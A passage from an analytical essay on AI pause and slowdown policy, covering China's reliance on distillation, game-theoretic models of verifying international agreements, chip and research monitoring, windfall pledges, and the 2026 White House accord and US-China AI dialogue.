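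Most of the remaining disagreement is factual, and much of it concerns Plan C's chance of success. Alexander gives a very good version of the plan a chance of over 90%. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it extremely implausible that one side could solve the problem of controlling superintelligence with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explains that he reached his figure by roughly halving his own 25% estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe, to reflect a world in which the plan went unusually well.

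Whether a campaign for unilateral stopping helps depends partly on how likely Plan C is to end well. Suppose, hypothetically, that a global pause has a 95% chance of ending well and the campaign raises the chance of such a pause from 10% to 15%. If Plan C has a 75% chance of ending well, the campaign improves the overall odds only if it lowers that chance by less than about 1.2 percentage points. If Plan C's chance is only 30%, the campaign could lower it by up to about 3.8 points and still improve the overall odds. If the campaign makes a global pause less likely, as Alexander expects, it has no such benefit in either case.

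Evidence could also help settle whether resignations change public opinion and whether a laboratory would follow another's pause. The events of 2026 are only a weak test of the second question, because no laboratory announced a full pause that it would end if others refused to join. Anthropic did not ask rivals to stop during its six-week delay, so the fact that they continued is little evidence of how they would answer Irving's offer. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint slows its rivals somewhat but achieves less than a third of what a common rule would.

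### How much China depends on American progress

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. In December 2026, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that this is probably wrong, because Chinese laboratories advance partly by following American ones. It estimated that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American ones.

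The article compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by drafting, or riding close behind a leader. Followers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can also adopt techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work, wait for training data to become cheaper, read published research or steal secrets.

The estimate of the current gap comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months. Epoch uses public release dates, but American developers often keep their best models internal for months. The ChinaTalk article therefore suggests adding two months, for a gap of about nine, although its headline estimate excludes this adjustment.

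The article relies mainly on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, for the larger figure. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that China makes up about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

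The next table shows how this could change the time China needs to catch up during a slowdown. It assumes that every American lab stops frontier work when China is 6.5 months behind. In one case, China continues at its present speed and catches up in 6.5 months. In the other, it immediately loses all the benefit of drafting, progresses at a slower but steady rate, and catches up in 13.5 months.

| Length of the American stop | American lead afterwards if China keeps its speed | Lead afterwards if China loses the benefit of drafting |
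|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 5.1 months | 5.8 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5.1 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 5.5 months | 0.7 months |

The true figure probably falls between the two columns, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from American models that were already public. That benefit would fade as they approached the American level and had less to copy.

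If the estimate is roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow China, even if Beijing did not decide to cooperate, because there would be less American work to copy. This would weaken the argument that an American pause removes no danger because China would create the same danger anyway. In most race models, by contrast, a rival slows because it expects less danger or has better odds of winning.

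A government could slow AI development without stopping it by limiting how much computing power laboratories use for frontier research. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce the American lead but not eliminate it, since each further step in capability requires multiplying the computing power used. On IFP's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so halving American computing power would shorten the lead by about three months. Cutting computing power by three quarters would shorten the lead by about 6.5 months, almost all of the current lead, if China continued to gain as much from drafting as before.

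The estimate of how much China gains from drafting is the weakest part of the argument. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce and that IFP relied partly on experiments with one Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from American models help Chinese labs get started on reasoning but are far from the main source of their progress. If so, cutting off access would slow them much less than the second column suggests.

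Analysts also disagree about how far China now trails the United States in AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 over a period when the United States was tightening its chip controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports a joint American and British government assessment that placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. If the gap is two months, the United States could lose its lead by pausing for three months while China kept its pace.

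ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, and has probably copied most there too. In February, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillation campaigns, and about 13 million of these came from one developer's campaign focused on agentic coding. This skill may matter most because a model that can write software well can also help build its successor or carry out cyberattacks.

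American developers are already trying to stop distillation without slowing down. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences last, China should fall further behind even without an American slowdown, and a slowdown would deprive it of less. The United States could still slow down more safely, because its lead would be longer.

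Delaying model releases for longer would protect the American lead better than limiting research, according to ChinaTalk, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. But American laboratories would keep building more capable systems internally, so the dangers of developing and using them would remain. Rivals would also see less of what American laboratories were doing.

ChinaTalk's argument applies to a slowdown across the American industry. If only one laboratory pauses, Chinese developers can still copy the other American laboratories, which can also overtake the one that paused. When Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks, it weakens its own position but barely reduces what China can learn from American work.

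## How agreements change the incentives

A government or company that pauses alone gives up part of its lead and has to hope its rivals pause too. An agreement lets each side make its restraint depend on the other's. It can change what each side believes the other will do, the chance of discovering cheating, the gain from winning, and the need to attack.

An agreement can sometimes work just by changing what each side expects the other to do. In the pause-or-race example, when a disaster is twice as bad as the prize is good (C = 2), an actor should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to pause. If a public agreement raises both sides' estimates from 50% to 70%, both switch from racing to pausing, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

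When C is below 1.5, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so a promise alone achieves nothing. The agreement also has to make cheating less attractive.

### How likely discovery has to be

Suppose both sides have agreed to pause, and one considers racing in secret. Honouring the pause gives it an expected payoff of 0.5. If it races and the other side never finds out, its expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.2C, the same as for racing alone. If the other side finds out in time, it races too, and the cheater gets 0.35 − 0.3C.

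Undiscovered cheating therefore gains 0.8 − 0.2C − 0.5, or 0.3 − 0.2C. A cheater who is discovered loses the difference between racing alone and racing together, which is 0.45 + 0.1C. Both sides honour the pause when the chance of discovery multiplied by this loss is at least as large as the gain, so the chance of discovery must be at least (0.3 − 0.2C)/(0.45 + 0.1C).

| C | Gain if nobody discovers the cheating | Loss from discovery | Chance of discovery needed |
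|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 18% |
| Above 1.5 | None | More than 0.60 | None |

Fear of the disaster helps sustain an agreement because it reduces the gain from racing alone and makes the race that would follow if cheating were discovered a worse punishment.

The calculation assumes that the other side would start racing if it discovered cheating. In the example, that is its best response only if its own C is below 3.5. Suppose a side with C = 4 has an agreement with a side for which C = 1. The more fearful side would stay paused even after discovering cheating, so its partner can expect 0.6 from cheating and 0.5 from honouring the pause, however good the inspections are. A different penalty could deter the partner. If discovery led to trade sanctions that reduced the cheater's payoff by 0.2, any chance of discovery above 50%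 would be enough.

Inspections can also remove a reason to attack. In the earlier sabotage example, the paused actor needed to be about 88% sure that its rival had a hidden programme before an attack was worthwhile. Suppose it is 90% sure, and inspectors then find nothing. If the inspectors detect 90% of hidden programmes and raise a false alarm in 1% of cases where there is none, the actor's suspicion should fall to about 48%, which is too low for an attack to be worthwhile.

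### Why an agreement can run out of time

Discovery deters cheating only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond, which is why Fudenberg and Koh found a limit on how late it can come. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the time available to respond can shrink during a pause even if both sides obey it.

In the model, one country leads and a follower is six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from what it learns from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up. That gives the leader 12 months to detect the follower's secret advance and restart its own work.

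Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap sooner. After a year of full compliance, the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7 months.

In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. By the same reasoning as in the pause-or-race example, the chance of discovery must be at least 0.7 divided by 2.2, or 32%, to deter a secret advance, and inspectors have to reach that level before the follower catches up. If they have half as long, they must find violations at twice the rate, which costs twice as much. If the time is short enough, monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating instead of racing.

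| Months into the pause | Months available to respond | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. The next table shows how that date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
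|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months after discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Shared safety research makes a joint pause safer, and so worth more to both countries. Equal computing power makes an agreement harder to start, because the follower no longer depends on the leader and can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Halving the cost of monitoring would let even these two countries start one. In the model, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power grows, so a limit on new chips would slow or stop the decline.

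Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a strategic defeat. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. The clock therefore matters only if the follower's temporary lead is useful in itself.

Deterring cheating also takes much less monitoring than making sure it fails. With just enough monitoring to make cheating not worthwhile, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for, even at the start of the pause.

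Extreme danger can undermine the agreement as well. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the full model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing, so its threat to race is not credible, as with the side with C = 4. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. The agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

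### When inspection exposes a side to attack

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose 2020 work Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who maps a country's data centres to count its chips also learns where an attack could hit them, and one who reads its training code can take valuable methods home.

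Suppose that in the pause-or-race example, inspections lower each side's payoff by L through lost security, whether or not it cheats. A monitored pause is then worth 0.5 − L to each side. Without an agreement both sides race, which is worth 0.35 to each when C = 0 and 0.05 when C = 1. They will accept inspections only if L is below 0.15 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Two sides that hardly fear the disaster therefore need the most inspection (a 67% chance of discovery) but will tolerate the least loss of security from it.

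Some verification methods reveal less than others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an AI system could read a laboratory's code and tell inspectors only whether it breaks the rules. Both sides would have to trust that system, and inspectors would have to make sure the laboratory showed it everything. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), states could, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would reveal very little about how a country uses its chips, but the country would lose the income from them.

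### Checking chips and research

Barnett examines an agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. States would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip from the factory, but could still use existing models. The agreement works best before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. New chips are easier to track than old ones because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips.

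Research is harder to observe. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to create about half of the new techniques in two well-known models. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually have to run bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

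Scher lists 28 possible ways to check for forbidden research, and several have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none ever has. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can help advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them in secret.

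No single method has to be very good. If five methods each have an independent 20% chance of exposing a hidden programme, together they have a 67% chance. In the pause-or-race example, that is just enough to deter an actor with no fear of disaster. In practice the chances are not independent, because a state skilled enough to evade one method may well evade the others.

### How governments could lose the ability to check

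Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five, assuming training lasts equally long. At the higher rate, it would take about three chips in two years. Training such a model would soon require less computing power than a fixed limit allows, so Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few months would also require limits on research.

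Governments could also lose track of AI chips, because smugglers leave no sales records and a state that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Even a government with nothing to hide may refuse to let a rival inspect its military data centres. Developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor.

Barnett considers some of these losses reversible, such as a refusal to accept inspectors, but others are almost impossible to undo. Nobody can withdraw a better algorithm once it is widely known, and a leading open model is easy to copy because its files take up only about a terabyte.

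There is a case for building the means of enforcement before deciding whether to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls these means an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt frontier AI on demand. Barnett adds that a government would need largely the same tools to slow or steer AI as to stop it. States that disagree about the danger could therefore still agree to build them. In their 2026 open letter, computer scientists called for something similar.

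### Making victory worth less

An agreement can also reduce how much the winner keeps. Suppose the winner in the pause-or-race example has to give the loser a fixed share of the prize. If C = 0, a share above 37.5% makes racing alone worth less than a joint pause, even without inspections. A 20% share lowers the required chance of discovery from 67% to 48%.

A windfall clause applies this idea to companies. Each promises to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the 2016 model of a race between teams, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw), where τ is the share of the prize that companies pledge and w is how they rate donated money, from 0 (as good as winning it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

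With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.4. If companies pledge half the prize and w is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28, the leader's safety rises to 0.72, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, even though it would give away half its winnings, because it is much more likely to have any. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.47.

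If w is 1, however, the pledge has no effect on safety, because a follower that sees no value in the donations has as much reason to overtake as before. Companies therefore have to agree on which causes to fund as well as how much to donate.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should bind only if every competitor joins, so that companies don't wait for others to sign. They find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous and rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The pledge is weakest at the end of the race, because a company that has won control of a transformative technology might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

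Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, propose that the leader in a technology race share some of its discoveries with the laggard, instead of paying it money, in return for restraint on the most dangerous work. A laggard that receives a single payment can keep racing. If the leader promises regular payments instead, the laggard knows they will stop once it is too far behind to be a threat. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

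They find that such a bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. But when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. The bargain also conflicts with Gan's result, since a laggard that stays close needs less time to catch up in secret. Technology that helps with medicine or safety but not with building stronger models would reduce this conflict, if the two sides could tell the difference.

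### Voluntary promises with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues model developers that choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely. Other developers or an institution punish only those that sign the agreement and then break it. Han and colleagues find that this improves the outcome for society in all the short races they consider, whereas punishing every risky developer can suppress innovation that would have been worth the risk.

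In the pause-or-race example, a penalty of 0.3 for discovered cheating, on top of the race that follows, lowers the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating at C = 0 from 67% to 40%. A side would accept this penalty voluntarily because a joint pause is worth 0.5 to it and a race only 0.35. With many competitors, some might prefer to stay out of the agreement and benefit from everyone else's restraint. A promise that takes effect only when all the leading competitors have signed, like the windfall pledge, would remove that temptation.

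### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a pause is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Each side's research is open to the other.

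Plan A would therefore change both beliefs and the chance of discovery. The difficulty is that its pause would last five years, while the agreement in Gan's main example fails after 18.9 months, or 25.5 with shared safety research. To last that long, Plan A would probably need a limit on the growth of computing power or much cheaper monitoring.

Pausing at the level of top human experts is also a concern, because AI that capable could do AI research itself. Barnett warns that inspectors would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. The six years between the agreement and the pause would at least give both countries time to build a system for this monitoring.

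The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens after it ends. In Gan's model, a two-year joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If the other country goes on to finish its own, less careful programme, the chance falls only from 99% to 79%. An agreement that covered the pause but not the restart would therefore leave most of the danger in place.

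### The White House Accord

The agreements that governments and companies reached in 2026 are much more modest. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that adds board oversight to internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

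On 3 December, officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

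These measures address accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. None of them limits the speed of development, so a company could pass every audit while training its next model as fast as it can. The accord doesn't change the prize for winning the race, and it includes no pause that a rival could break. It could still be useful later if the government added a speed limit, because the leading developers would already have auditors who could check compliance.

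Those auditors would need the power to stop a system as well as access to it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It proposes a first step that a laboratory could take alone, which is to publish who has the power to stop a system, whether anyone has used or tested that power, and how long it takes to build a system compared with checking it. A laboratory could do this without slowing down, and if several published their building and checking times, they could use those figures to set a common limit.

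### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

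The summit on 19 November produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

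The incident channel is probably the most useful part. If AI agents broke into a Chinese government network, then before deciding how to respond, Beijing could ask whether the American government had sent them. That reduces the risk of an attack based on a mistake. The promise about military decisions has a similar purpose, but each side would struggle to check the other's command systems. Neither measure helps a government find out whether its rival is secretly building a stronger model.

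Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In Gan's model, measures like this make a pause easier to police. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader extends it to 14.9. But the follower also has to agree to the pause, and China responded to the restrictions by threatening countermeasures.

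### Incumbents, outsiders and hidden work

One objection to an agreement is that it protects whoever is already ahead. A pause freezes the gap between the leader and everyone else, so followers may see it as a way to keep them behind permanently. In Gan's model, if the leader expects 55% of the control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement fails after 10.8 months instead of 18.9. The best answer is to offer the follower more than it could expect from a race, through shared profits or technology, because a follower that gains more from restraint is less tempted to cheat.

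A limit that applies only to the largest training runs burdens smaller companies less than general rules do. Under the regime Barnett describes, they could keep training small or specialised models. They still could not overtake the companies that had built the best models before the limit took effect, and those companies would not have to license their models to them unless the agreement required it.

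Critics also expect work to move to countries that stay out of an agreement. Barnett thinks members could manage a few such countries with diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, but not if those countries had already acquired large numbers of chips. Members would therefore have to control chip sales early, while a handful of factories still make nearly all the advanced chips. Stopping researchers from emigrating would be harder than controlling chips. But a country outside the agreement would have less to copy once the leaders had stopped, which is why ChinaTalk expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

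Hidden work inside member countries is the hardest problem. Even a modest chance of discovery can deter an actor that fears the disaster, so inspectors do not have to find all of it. Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors would leave. But that guess mainly concerns people who break their own country's law. A government running a secret programme could protect its scientists from prosecution and pay for the work itself.

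AI that can do research would make such a programme easier to hide, because a government could copy the system instead of recruiting scientists who might talk. Scher thinks inspectors would have one advantage, since constant surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of people. But inspectors would first have to find the computers, and some of the systems might be small enough to run on consumer hardware.
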